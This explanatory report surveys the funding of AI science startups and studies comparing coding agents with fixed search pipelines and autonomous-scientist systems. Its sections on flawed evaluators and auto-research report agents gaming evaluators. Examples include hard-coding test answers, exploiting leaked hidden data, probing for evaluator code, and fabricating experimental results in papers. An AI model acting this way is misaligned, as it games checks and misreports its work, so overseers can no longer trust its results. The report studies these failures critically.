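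Investors may also be paying for data that nobody else has, an advantage that Maini thinks could grow with every cycle of Periodic's experiments. Warp's chemists will wear cameras and pressure-sensing gloves so that the company can train models on how they work. Kevin Weil, who led OpenAI's science unit until April and then founded Warp, says AI has changed chemistry less than software or mathematics because the models "need to see that data". Companies can collect such data without an agent, however, and Periodic's founders say it is still an open question whether what a model learns about superconductors helps with magnets. If it does not, the data would be worth less.

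Nor is each round an independent judgement. CuspAI raised its $100 million after Lila and Periodic had announced or arranged bigger sums, and Fortune suggested in 2025 that competition from rivals may have prompted it. Many of the same names also keep turning up:

- Midha made the case for Periodic's seed round while at Andreessen Horowitz, and Midha's new investment vehicle was to lead the next round.
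- Nvidia, directly or through its venture arm, backed Lila, Periodic and Radical AI, and it sells the chips that such companies need.
- Dean put personal money into Periodic, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), a year before starting Discovery Loop.
- Alphabet invested in Discovery Loop and was also taking part in Isomorphic's financing.

Alphabet's choice to invest in each design is probably the most sensible one for a company that can afford it, if nobody knows which design will work best.

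The size of a funding round also depends on what the company has to buy. A laboratory needs furnaces, robots and people to repair them, whereas a team with a good evaluator can rent AlphaEvolve from Google and never appear in funding news. If score-only pipelines found as much for a hundredth of the cost, they would attract less investment because they would need less money. Google pays for its own discovery systems out of its ordinary budget, so that spending doesn't appear in any funding round.

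Valuations are also hard to interpret. Astromech, which uses evolutionary data to predict where biology will fail, raised $20 million at a $3.8 billion valuation (Dina, 2026, *Astromech raised $20mn at a $3.8bn valuation*). Its valuation was more than four times Warp's, though it raised less than a tenth as much. Astromech's investors bought about half a percent of the company, while Warp's bought about a quarter. A valuation based on such a small sale is weak evidence of what the whole company would sell for.

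Public investors are more sceptical than private ones. Maini compares Periodic with two listed companies that use computers to discover drugs and materials. In June 2026 Recursion Pharmaceuticals was worth $1.7 billion, with $66 million of revenue over the previous year, and Schrödinger was worth $1.1 billion, with $256 million of revenue in 2025. Neither is a close match for a young company that hopes to find a superconductor, but Recursion has run highly automated laboratories for years, and public investors value it at about a quarter of what private investors were reportedly willing to pay for Periodic.

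Money from customers is somewhat better evidence, because customers can see whether the work helps them. Periodic reportedly has paying customers in the semiconductor industry, and Amazon has agreed to spend up to $100 million with Lila. But the laboratories will use Amazon's cloud service, so some of that money may return to Amazon. Customer satisfaction also shows only that the service is better than the company's previous method, which may have been as basic as a chemist using a spreadsheet.

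The funding is much stronger evidence of a move toward agents than of what agents can do, partly because it helps cause that move. According to gentic.news, Periodic has hired more than 20 researchers from Meta, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Discovery Loop grew to 43 people in about three months and says it runs experiments on the scale of much larger organisations. These researchers will spend the next few years building agents even if their investors have misjudged what agents can do.

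Later funding rounds should be more informative than the first ones because investors will have laboratory results to examine. Maini attributes Periodic's reported rise in value to early sales, not to a scientific breakthrough, and warns that several years without a clear result would make each new round harder to justify. Outsiders would still see only the valuation, not the laboratory results. If Periodic published the recipe for a new superconductor, however, any laboratory with a furnace could test the claim by trying to make the material.

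## Experiments that compare agents with fixed pipelines on scored tasks

Investors have to guess whether an agent will search better than a fixed rule, but where software can score the results, researchers can test this by giving both the same model, evaluator and budget. Several groups published roughly this kind of comparison in 2026. The agents mostly scored higher, though some of their leads came from weak baselines or from evaluators that rewarded the wrong thing.

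### The same agent with and without its own tests

Most comparisons of an agent with a pipeline change many things at once. The agent usually has a longer memory, more freedom and a different cost, any of which could explain a better result. Peng and colleagues isolated one factor, the agent's ability to run its own tests. In their system, AgenticEvolve, three agents work on the same problem in parallel. Each remembers its earlier attempts, can read any program the three have submitted, and decides which to build on. Between submissions, it can write its own test scripts and run them up to ten times. The researchers then removed these tests and changed nothing else.

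The researchers compared both versions with OpenEvolve, a score-only pipeline. The systems had to improve heuristics for bin packing, in the same setting as FunSearch's, and for job-shop scheduling. In the scheduling problem, a rule decides which waiting job a machine takes next, and the score measures how late the jobs finish compared with a published rule. The researchers hid the evaluator's test cases but explained how they had generated them, so an agent could make similar ones.

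Each system ran five times on each problem with each of three small, cheap models. The agents made 90 submissions per run, and OpenEvolve could make up to 180. The table gives average results on the hidden cases, and lower is better for both problems. Bin packing results are the percentage of bins used above a theoretical minimum, and scheduling results are lateness relative to the published rule. The last column gives the number of formal evaluations (counted calls to the evaluator) that the agent with tests needed to match OpenEvolve's final result.

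| Problem and model | Agent with tests | Agent without tests | OpenEvolve | Evaluations to match OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin packing, DeepSeek | 3.42% | 5.54% | 5.74% | 7 |
| Bin packing, GLM | 4.46% | 6.30% | 5.54% | 17 |
| Bin packing, Qwen | 3.70% | 5.98% | 6.13% | 3 |
| Scheduling, DeepSeek | 0.840 | 0.970 | 0.911 | 19 |
| Scheduling, GLM | 0.847 | 0.928 | 0.931 | 26 |
| Scheduling, Qwen | 0.820 | 0.981 | 0.978 | 8 |

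The agent with tests had the best average in all six cases, and in five of them it matched OpenEvolve's final result within 20 evaluations. It also led on cases not used in the search. On OR1, FunSearch's heuristic used 5.30% more bins than the minimum, while the agent's heuristics averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% more.

Without tests, the agent did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve in any of the six cases. It could still remember its attempts and choose which program to build on, so control over the search brought no measurable gain by itself. With five runs per case, a modest difference could easily go undetected, but the averages don't consistently favour either system.

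One of the bin-packing runs shows what the tests were good for. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that under best fit, 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which no item could fill. It then estimated U(L), the space that a bin with L units free would end up wasting. An item of size s should go into the bin with the highest value of

U(L) − U(L − s)

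because that choice adds the least expected waste, or removes the most. Suppose an item of size 60 arrives and two bins have 75 and 120 units free. With the agent's final values, using the first bin raises its expected waste from 9 units to about 11, because nothing will fit in the gap of 15. Using the second raises it from 9 to just under 10, so the item goes there.

The agent also used its own sequences to tune the 13 numbers that define U. Its first submission cut the excess on the hidden cases from 6.55% to 5.39%. Tuning alone would not have achieved this. Earlier in the run, the agent had tuned a simpler scoring table and reached only 5.99% on its own sequences, while the new rule reached 5.41% after tuning.

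The count of formal evaluations understates the resources the agent used because it leaves out the agent's own tests. Reducing formal evaluations is valuable if each one takes many resources and a rough substitute takes few, but it is worth little if the substitute takes just as many.

The agent's cost advantage depended on the model. With DeepSeek and Qwen, the agent matched OpenEvolve's final result for $0.08 to $0.19, while complete OpenEvolve runs cost $0.64 to $3.06. OpenEvolve was expensive with DeepSeek because the model produced very long reasoning when it couldn't run code. With GLM, the agent's complete bin-packing runs cost $4.48 on average against OpenEvolve's $0.69, and the two achieved about the same results for the same money. Most of the agent's cost with GLM came from sending its growing conversation back to the model at every step, so a provider's price for repeated text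 can determine which design is cheaper.

At small budgets, the tests could even be a disadvantage. On the scheduling problem, the agent without them made several cheap improvements while the other was still running experiments. The researchers did not check whether the agent without tests would have caught up if it had kept submitting until it had spent as much money as the other.

### Recovering equations from data

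Peng and colleagues also gave the agents data and asked them to find the equation that had produced it. They chose 12 problems with known equations from a benchmark, and counted a run as a success if the system recovered the equation's structure with at most negligible extra terms. This time the agents' tests could use the same training data as the evaluator.

| System | Can run its own tests | Equations recovered | Formal evaluations | Model cost |
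|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticEvolve | Yes | 11 | 316 | $6.54 |
| AgenticEvolve without tests | No | 6 | 3,988 | $12.12 |
| SR-Scientist | Yes | 6 | 83 | $6.59 |
| LLM-SR | No | 3 | 12,000 | $111.34 |

LLM-SR is a score-only pipeline, and SR-Scientist is an agent with a tool for analysing data. PySR, a program that searches for equations without a language model, recovered one equation.

One problem concerned the growth of a population P over time t:

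dP/dt = P × (a + bP + c sin ωt)

Once ω is known, finding a, b and c is a routine calculation. But when the evaluator fitted all four numbers together, it converged on a wrong value of ω, so the correct equation got a very poor score. The agents with tests tried many values of ω on the training data, kept the one that fitted best and wrote it into the program. Two of the three succeeded with their first submission. One agent without tests had to try values by submitting them, and succeeded on its 107th submission.

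The agent's advantage was that nobody had to anticipate this problem, since a person who knew about it could add the same scan to a fixed pipeline in a few lines of code.

SR-Scientist's results suggest that letting an agent run tests isn't enough. On two problems it failed to solve, it made nearly a thousand analysis calls each but submitted only two different equations. Its overall success rate was no better than AgenticEvolve's without tests. But each system ran only once on each problem, so the exact ranking could change in a repeat.

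### AgentDiscover and CORAL

Farahbakhsh and colleagues used stronger models and a wider range of tasks. They tested AgentDiscover on 24 problems in mathematics, computer systems, biology and programming, and it finished first or tied for first on all but one. In seven past contests run by AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, AgentDiscover's programs would have beaten every human entrant. They also ran OpenEvolve on five of those contests with the same model and budget, and its programs would have placed between first and 37th.

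The clearest comparison used an exercise published by Anthropic, in which a program must send many values through a decision tree on a simulated processor in as few clock cycles as possible. All five systems used Claude Opus 5. OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve follow search rules set in advance, EvoX is a pipeline that can revise its search rule when progress stalls, and CORAL and AgentDiscover let agents direct the search. The table gives the fewest cycles each system had reached at a given level of spending on the model.

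| System | At $25 | At $50 | At $100 | At $118 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDiscover (agents) | 1,016 | 976 | 960 | 960 |
| CORAL (agents) | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| EvoX (pipeline) | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 | 1,098 |
| ShinkaEvolve (pipeline) | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 | 1,156 |
| OpenEvolve (pipeline) | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 | 1,174 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any rival did with $118. But CORAL, the other agent system, did worse than EvoX at every level of spending, and at $25 it was also behind OpenEvolve. The two agent systems finished 188 cycles apart, while CORAL and EvoX finished only 50 apart. On this task, a buyer could have predicted very little about a system's performance from knowing that it was an agent.

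CORAL did better on other tasks, beating OpenEvolve and EvoX in all five AtCoder contests where the researchers ran all three. It also matched or beat the pipelines on 11 standard problems in mathematics and computer systems, but most of the scores for those problems came from CORAL's own developers, which makes them weaker evidence.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute AgentDiscover's lead over CORAL to its handling of memory. When an agent stalls or its conversation becomes too expensive to continue, it writes down a lesson and stops, and a new agent starts with an empty memory and access to the database. Restarting this way after a stall of more than five candidates made an improvement more likely. A second agent that reviews past sessions and writes advice also helped. In 15 pairs of searches continued from the same starting points, a new agent beat the previous best within two attempts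 73% of the time with advice and 33% without it.

People made these design decisions. If those decisions explain most of the lead over CORAL, better engineering around a pipeline might also close some of the gap.

Each of the main results also comes from a single run, and single runs can rank two systems in the wrong order. In Peng and colleagues' data on bin packing with GLM, the agent's average excess was 1.08 points lower than OpenEvolve's, but each system's results had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. If the results were normally distributed, comparing one run of each would put OpenEvolve ahead about one time in six.

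AgentDiscover's lead on the processor task is probably too large to be luck, especially since it appeared at every budget, but many of the other margins are much smaller. A single run can't show that one method will usually beat another, though it is enough to set a mathematical record, since a better bound counts however the system found it.

### Fewer candidates, each with more work

Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, asked whether a search should use its budget on many quick candidates or on fewer that get more thought. Their system, Vesper, uses a fixed rule to choose the starting program. A coding agent then reads the program, changes it, runs it and fixes the errors before the evaluator scores it. The task was to fit 26 non-overlapping circles into a unit square and make the sum of their radii as large as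 possible.

Vesper and OpenEvolve used the same model, and each had 40 million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. OpenEvolve produced about 1,510 candidates and reached a sum of 2.541. Vesper produced about 452 and reached 2.636, slightly above AlphaEvolve's result. It passed OpenEvolve's final score after about 5 million tokens, which cost roughly $50.

Vesper's tokens were more expensive, so Ishibashi and colleagues also gave OpenEvolve enough tokens to match Vesper's total cost of about $391. OpenEvolve produced 4,239 candidates but scored only 2.502. Judging by the price per token, this longer run used a cheaper model than Vesper did. The equal-cost comparison is therefore less fair than it looks, because OpenEvolve had already scored higher with Vesper's model for $245.

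Vesper's success fits AgenticEvolve's results, because its agents could test their work but did not control which program they started from. Reading the database of past attempts brought them no clear benefit. In both systems, testing seems to have mattered more than access to the history. That weakens the case for simply giving models their history, which had looked promising in the SimpleEvol experiments. But Ishibashi and colleagues studied one task with two runs per condition, and a long history may be more useful when a search lasts for days.

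### A classical optimiser that kept up

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) provides the main contrary evidence. It compares nine methods for improving the training of a small language model. Each trial trained the model for five minutes, and each method had 24 hours of training time and three runs. The score was the average number of bits the trained model needed to encode a byte of unseen text, so lower was better. The starting settings scored about 0.991.

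A system that let Claude Opus 4.6 rewrite the training code reached 0.9770. TPE, a 2011 optimiser that uses no language model, reached 0.9768 by adjusting 14 settings. TPE divides past trials into good ones and the rest, and favours values that are much more common among the good ones. The difference of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two effectively tied. That is still a poor result for the language model, because it could change anything in the code and its thinking time did not count against the 24 hours.

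Ferreira and colleagues got their best result, 0.9739, from a hybrid called Centaur. It is built on CMA-ES, another classical optimiser, which draws each new combination of settings x from a bell-shaped cloud of possibilities:

x ~ N(μ, σ²C)

Here μ is the centre of the cloud, σ is its overall width, and C describes which settings tend to improve together. CMA-ES updates all three as results come in. On 30% of trials, Centaur gives them to a language model, which can replace the optimiser's suggestion. In one case, the model changed suggested batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware. CMA-ES could have found this only by trial and error.

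The hybrid performed worse when the language model had more control. When two smaller open models made 80% of the choices instead of 30%, the scores worsened to 0.9849 and 0.9902, compared with 0.9785 for CMA-ES alone. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best as a complement to classical optimisers. This is close to the opposite of Gwern's view, since the fixed rule controls the search and the model's suggestions are only an occasional input.

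The study is weaker evidence against agents than it appears, because its "agent" had no tools. It received the best code so far and a list of past results, and wrote a complete new version in one request. It couldn't run a short experiment first or check how much memory its code would need. A fixed rule then kept the new version only if the score improved. The "agent" was therefore more like FunSearch's model than the agents in AgenticEvolve. Peng and colleagues found that an agent without tests did no better than a pipeline.

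The models have also improved since, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 later in the year. In Ferreira and colleagues' study, replacing an open model of 27 billion parameters with Claude Opus 4.6 improved the code-editing system's result from 0.9814 to 0.9770, but replacing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve it. A fair repeat would give a current model its own tests, count their computing time against the 24 hours, and cover more than one task.

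### How strong the pipelines were

Several of these experiments compare agents mainly with OpenEvolve, which may be easy to beat. Gupta and colleagues ranked it last among 30 fixed search rules. They also compared the best of five runs from each rule with the best of five from a simple baseline, which always builds on the best program so far. They estimated that the full OpenEvolve recipe would beat this baseline on at least seven of 12 combinations of model and problem about 3% of the time.

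The most successful rule built on the best program 80% of the time and otherwise picked any earlier program at random. It beat the baseline in 91% of the resampled comparisons. But when researchers test 30 rules, one will often look good by chance, and the result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for this. A developer therefore has little reason to use an elaborate search rule. Beating OpenEvolve is also not enough to show that an agent beats pipelines in general. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Ishibashi and colleagues included the simple baseline.

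Pelleriti and colleagues describe another improvement that takes little compute. They took programs from partway through pipeline runs on mathematical problems and used a classical optimiser to tune the numbers in them, with only 24 calls to the evaluator. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best one from the full run. In one case, the pipeline's best program scored 0.521 after 100 iterations, while a tuned program from earlier in the same run scored 0.886.

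So language models in these pipelines may spend much of their time on work that a conventional optimiser could do better. Agents that can run tests can write their own optimiser, as the bin-packing agent did, and this could account for part of their lead over the pipelines. A pipeline that automatically tuned every promising program would be a stronger baseline.

The equation experiments come closest to such a comparison, because the evaluator fitted the constants for every system that used a language model. The agent with tests still recovered 11 equations, compared with 3 for LLM-SR. Its advantage there cannot come only from access to an optimiser, although the growth equation shows that knowing when the standard optimiser had failed sometimes helped.

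### Evaluators that reward the wrong thing

A flawed evaluator can distort a comparison between systems. In one problem that Farahbakhsh and colleagues took from earlier work, a program must remove noise from a signal. The original evaluator did not check the length of the output, so a program could return just two data points and get an excellent score for smoothness. AgentDiscover scored 0.926 this way, and CORAL came second with 0.823. After the researchers corrected the evaluator and reran the other systems, AgentDiscover scored 0.795 and CORAL 0.779, so AgentDiscover's lead fell from 0.103 to 0.016.

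Even the corrected evaluator favours smooth outputs so strongly that the true signal, with all the noise removed, would score only 0.727, lower than every system in the comparison. The ranking therefore shows which system was best at raising the score, but it is much weaker evidence of which was best at recovering the signal. Farahbakhsh and colleagues kept the formula so that their results would be comparable with earlier ones.

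A leak of hidden data can affect scores more than the choice of system does. In a server load-balancing task, AgentDiscover's programs were supposed to prepare for a hidden future workload. The evaluator replayed the same workloads every time and returned whatever a program printed. Some programs printed the data, and later ones contained the answers. This raised the best score from 0.153 to 0.201. Without the leak, AgentDiscover's best score was 0.004 higher than CORAL's, so the leak added about 12 times that lead.

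Stronger models may produce more programs that cheat. In Vesper, a separate agent checked each candidate program for cheating. It flagged between 8% and 17% of those written by GPT-5.2-Codex, but none written by a smaller model. When Ishibashi and colleagues switched off this check, some programs scored more than 10 billion on the circle problem, where the best valid score is about 2.636. Scores that high are obviously false, but a program that cheated to raise its score from 2.60 to 2.63 would be much harder to notice.

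Cheating can also distort comparisons between agents. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to write software that identifies verses of the Quran in imperfect speech transcripts. Over three runs each, Codex's average error was 0.007 and Claude Code's was 0.078. Much of Codex's lead came from writing the answers for individual test recordings into its code. Each of its final programs contained between 19 and 41 such verse numbers, while Claude Code's contained none.

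The researchers then added recordings that the agents could not see, stopped showing the correct answers in error reports, told the agents about the new test and isolated the runs from one another. The memorised answers and the tenfold lead disappeared, but Codex was still better at finding and separating the verses on the unseen recordings, with an error of 0.085 against 0.121. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, it is unclear which one stopped Codex from cheating.

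In Peng and colleagues' experiment, some agents got around the ban on tests. In one bin-packing run, an agent compared about 150 rules inside a program it had submitted for evaluation, then returned the rankings in an error message. This probably inflated the results of the version without tests slightly, so the benefit of testing may be larger than published. Other agents tried to reconstruct the hidden test cases or find the evaluator's code, but the researchers' audit found that none succeeded in the final runs.

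In an earlier equation run, an agent used an error message to locate the training data and found the value of ω from it. The answer then spread to the other two agents through their shared archive. The researchers closed the leak and repeated the runs. Systems in which agents read one another's work, such as CORAL and AgentDiscover, may therefore need stricter checks than a single agent would.

An agent with tools can deliberately investigate an evaluator, so an unfixed flaw in the evaluator will tend to favour the agent over a fixed pipeline. Small leads in this literature therefore deserve more suspicion than large ones.

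### What this means for Gwern's argument

These experiments mostly concern Gwern's claim that agents are better at thinking. They provide little evidence on the economic claim, since these pipelines have no approval step for an agent to remove. But the economic argument should include the time people spent repairing evaluators, isolating the agents and reading logs for signs of cheating. If agents need more of this supervision than pipelines do, it will take up some of the time saved on approvals.

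The best-supported part of the intelligence claim is that a model finds better answers when it can design its own tests. Peng and colleagues found this on both heuristic problems and with all three models, while holding almost everything else constant. There is much weaker evidence that a model is better than a fixed rule at choosing which earlier attempts to build on. AgentDiscover lets the model make both decisions, so its results cannot separate their effects.

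The agents' tests were also unusually easy to run. On the heuristic problems, the researchers told the agents how to generate realistic test cases, and on the equation problems they supplied the data. An agent working on chemistry might have to run a real reaction for each test, which would take laboratory time.

It is also unclear whether the advantage will grow as models improve. Peng and colleagues used only small models, and Farahbakhsh and colleagues did not vary the model on a fixed task. A more decisive experiment would use a frontier model to compare an agent with a simple pipeline that tunes its best programs automatically. It would run both systems many times and count the agent's tests and supervision as part of the resources it uses. If the agent still performed clearly better, a laboratory with a good evaluator would have little reason to keep a fixed search rule.

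## How autonomous scientists perform where no automatic score exists

The experiments that compared agents with fixed pipelines all had a program that could score every candidate. Most sciences have no such program. For example, nobody can write one that reads an explanation of why some neurons die early and scores how true it is, let alone how much it matters. People have to judge the work themselves or run an experiment that may take weeks.

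Developers have built agents even for research where no automatic score exists. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, does machine learning research. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, and Google's Co-Scientist suggest medical treatments. Kosmos, from Edison Scientific, searches existing data for findings, and a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden experiments on yeast. The work that people still do differs from system to system.

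| System | Who chose the question | Who ran the experiments | Who judged the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | The system, within areas people set | The system, on a computer | A language model |
| Robin | People named the disease, Robin proposed treatments | People | Robin, then people |
| Co-Scientist | People | People | People, using laboratory tests |
| Kosmos | People | Nobody, since the data already existed | People |
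| Chalmers yeast system | People set the scope, a fixed procedure picked hypotheses | Robots, with some human help | Statistical tests, then people |

### Sakana's return to a score

The first AI Scientist worked in three areas of machine learning, and people supplied the starting code for each. Sakana did not submit the system's papers to human reviewers. A second version in 2025 did not need starting code, and a conference workshop accepted one of its papers. This was a modest success, because workshops usually accept work that is more preliminary than main conference papers.

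Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, describe the latest version. They think fully autonomous research agents consider too narrow a range of ideas and settle for small gains. Their system gives researchers more chances to steer, and it again uses a score. A researcher writes a short brief, and one agent turns it into an evaluation program that returns a single number. Other agents check the program before the search begins, and the final test must use data that the search did not use.

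Working this way, the system produced an optimiser that matched or beat CMA-ES on five of seven simulated control tasks it had not trained on. Sakana's best result with human reviewers is a paper that the ALIFE 2026 conference accepted. A development version of the system helped with the paper, and people checked it and made limited edits before acceptance.

The approach suits questions that amount to improving a program. It is less clear what number an agent should maximise to find out why a training method works. If the agent that writes the evaluator misinterprets the brief, the only automatic safeguard is another agent, which may also misinterpret it.

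### 117 papers at $9 each

In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how good machine-written papers are. They gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics, with three attempts at each. The agents chose their own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote 117 papers, at about $9 per paper. FARS, a more elaborate system from the company Analemma, had reportedly spent about $1,040 per paper.

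An automatic reviewer given only the manuscript then scored the papers on the ten-point scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. It also scored 102 papers by FARS and 200 that people had submitted to ICLR in 2025. Finally, Zhang and colleagues compared each of the 117 papers with its code and logs.

| Source of papers | Mean automatic score | Paper contradicts its own files | False references | Too few experiments |
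|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, accepted by ICLR | 5.59 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| People, rejected by ICLR | 5.34 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| FARS | 5.06 | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Claude Code scored slightly better with the automated reviewer than the average human submission, which would have scored 5.42 at the conference's usual acceptance rate. But the automated reviewer's scores barely distinguished good papers from bad ones. Its average scores for accepted and rejected human papers differed by only 0.25 points, while human reviewers' scores differed by 1.52. If its scores were normally distributed, it would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

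It also missed problems that were not visible in the manuscript. Some papers reported results from comparisons that the agent never ran. Others described components that were missing from the code or gave numbers that differed from the saved results. When Zhang and colleagues had agents review the papers again with access to the files, the average score fell by about 0.85 points for Claude Code and Kimi Code and by 0.42 for Codex. Both kinds of automatic reviewer also gave credit for honestly reported negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength.

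The agents failed in different ways. Codex rarely fabricated anything, but it often stopped after a small pilot study. Kimi Code planned the most experiments, spent the least time on them and fabricated much of what it did not run. Running Codex on faster hardware did not help, so Zhang and colleagues blamed poor experimental design. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top conference.

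Nobody checked the 200 human papers against their code, so the study doesn't show how much more often agents misreport their results than people do. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the error rates may have fallen. The cost of checking is a more lasting problem. If a researcher paid $50 an hour needed five hours to check a paper that cost $9 to write, checking would cost almost 28 times as much as writing.

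### Following the scientific method

The agents in that study formed a hypothesis, planned an experiment, ran it and wrote it up. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) tested whether steps like these improve an agent's work. Smith's agent wrote programs to find DNA motifs, the short patterns that proteins recognise when they attach to DNA. In each round it had to state a hypothesis, predict the effect on its score, write the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. When it got stuck, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem.

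The process seemed to work. Its best program averaged 0.842 at telling real binding sites from shuffled DNA, on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. STREME, a standard program for the task, scored 0.803 and took 11 times as long.

Smith then compared ten versions of the loop with a much simpler method, selecting among independent attempts from the same model. Seven of the ten did no better. The full procedure did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version had almost no procedure and showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt. On separate genomic data, the best program from the loops and the best independent attempt scored within 0.002 of each other.

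Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling, selecting and recombining what a model already knows, and that systems like AlphaEvolve were right to rely on selection from outside the model. One task is not enough evidence for such a broad conclusion. The task also had an automatic score, and independent sampling works best on tasks that have one. Smith expects repeated cycles to help more when the feedback comes from laboratory experiments, as it does for Robin.

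The result still matters for research without a score, where readers have to rely partly on how sensible the reasoning looks. Smith's agent produced a tidy record of hypotheses and predictions, but most of that record had little to do with how good the program was. Peng and colleagues found that letting agents run tests helped a lot, so an agent's experiments probably deserve more trust than its account of them.

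### Drugs for biologists to test

A researcher gives Robin the name of a disease, and the system reads the literature and proposes drugs and experiments. People then do the laboratory work and return the data for Robin to analyse, according to Lab Manager's *How Agent-Based AI Is Reshaping Scientific Discovery Workflows*. Robin's team tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping a layer of cells in the retina to clear debris, and picked ripasudil, a drug used mainly for glaucoma, according to ITIF's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Could Strengthen Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2026). Robin also proposed the follow-up experiments, which pointed to possible new drug targets.

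FutureHouse said that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed this class of drug for the disease before. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, the team also said the find was not yet a "move-37" moment, referring to a startling move by the Go program AlphaGo. Some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect. Andrew White of FutureHouse welcomed this because it meant they believed the idea, and said the discovery would help patients either way. Whether it does depends on clinical trials, and so far the support for ripasudil comes from experiments on cells.

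Co-Scientist has the narrower job of producing and ranking hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). A scientist describes a goal, and several agents built on Google's Gemini models write hypotheses, criticise them and combine the best ones. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in a tournament of debates. Each hypothesis gets an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players, which rises when it wins a debate.

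These ratings rose as the system ran longer, but they only measure how convincing the output is to a language model. In a small test with 11 research problems, experts ranked the output of four AI systems from best to worst. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36. Random ranking would give each system an average of 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight.

The laboratory results are better evidence. For acute myeloid leukaemia, Co-Scientist chose among approved drugs, and oncologists picked five of its top 30 suggestions to test. Three slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. In a harder version, the system had to find drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease. Experts selected three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. For liver fibrosis, experts chose three of the targets it proposed, and drugs for two of them reduced scarring in miniature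 livers grown from human cells.

Successful results in cell tests vary widely. KIRA6 halved the growth of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar for non-cancerous cells, which is a promising margin. But halving the growth of two of the other three leukaemia lines took 870 and 1,750 nanomolar. A dose high enough to treat those would harm the non-cancerous cells first.

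Binimetinib, the strongest of the first five, had already done poorly on its own in a trial with heavily pretreated leukaemia patients. Co-Scientist suggested giving it at the start of treatment instead. When the researchers later asked for a more detailed clinical plan, it recommended the drug for frail, heavily pretreated patients because it would interact less with their other medicines. That reason may be sensible, but these patients are similar to those in the earlier trial, and it takes an oncologist to notice the problem.

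Co-Scientist's most striking success was on a question about antibiotic resistance. A group of microbiologists had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species, but had not published the answer. In two days, Co-Scientist produced the same answer as its top-ranked hypothesis, which was that the DNA uses the tails of different viruses to get into new hosts. This is strong evidence that it can find a good answer, but much weaker evidence that it can find good questions, because the microbiologists had already chosen one that they knew had an interesting answer.

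Co-Scientist contains agents, but it is a proposal tool. It selects which ideas to develop and leaves the choice of what to test to people. Google DeepMind (2026) is offering it to individual researchers as Hypothesis Generation, so Google apparently expects demand for this division of labour.

### Which statements Kosmos gets right

Kosmos works with existing data, so it doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. A scientist supplies a dataset and a goal, and the system works for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, *Kosmos*, 2025). In each cycle it runs up to ten analyses and literature searches, adds the results to a shared record, and uses that record to choose its next tasks. On average, it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code per run.

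Scientists checked 102 statements from three Kosmos reports without seeing the code or papers cited for them. The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Type of statement | Accurate | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Based on data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Based on the literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Interpretation of the two together | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

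With only 19 interpretations, the true accuracy for that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Still, the low measured accuracy fits the evaluators' observation that Kosmos tends to overstate its claims. In one test, it correctly worked out how cooled mouse brains save energy, matching an unpublished study. But it also ruled out another explanation, even though the data were a single snapshot of chemical levels and could not settle the matter.

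Each discovery in a Kosmos report contains about 25 claims. At Kosmos's overall accuracy, about five would be wrong, and the interpretations that tie the story together are the most likely to be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues say that no automatic method can reliably tell whether a claim is accurate, new and important. Each discovery rests on eight or nine of the agents' analyses or searches. If an expert needed two hours to redo each analysis or search, checking a single discovery would take about 17 hours, longer than the whole Kosmos run.

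Kosmos could still be worth using. Scientists who worked with it estimated that a full run did about six months of their work. Another estimate, based on the number of papers it read and analyses it ran, came to about four months. Both estimates are probably too high. The second assumes that someone would have wanted every analysis done, and Mitchener and colleagues did not assess whether Kosmos had chosen the most promising ones.

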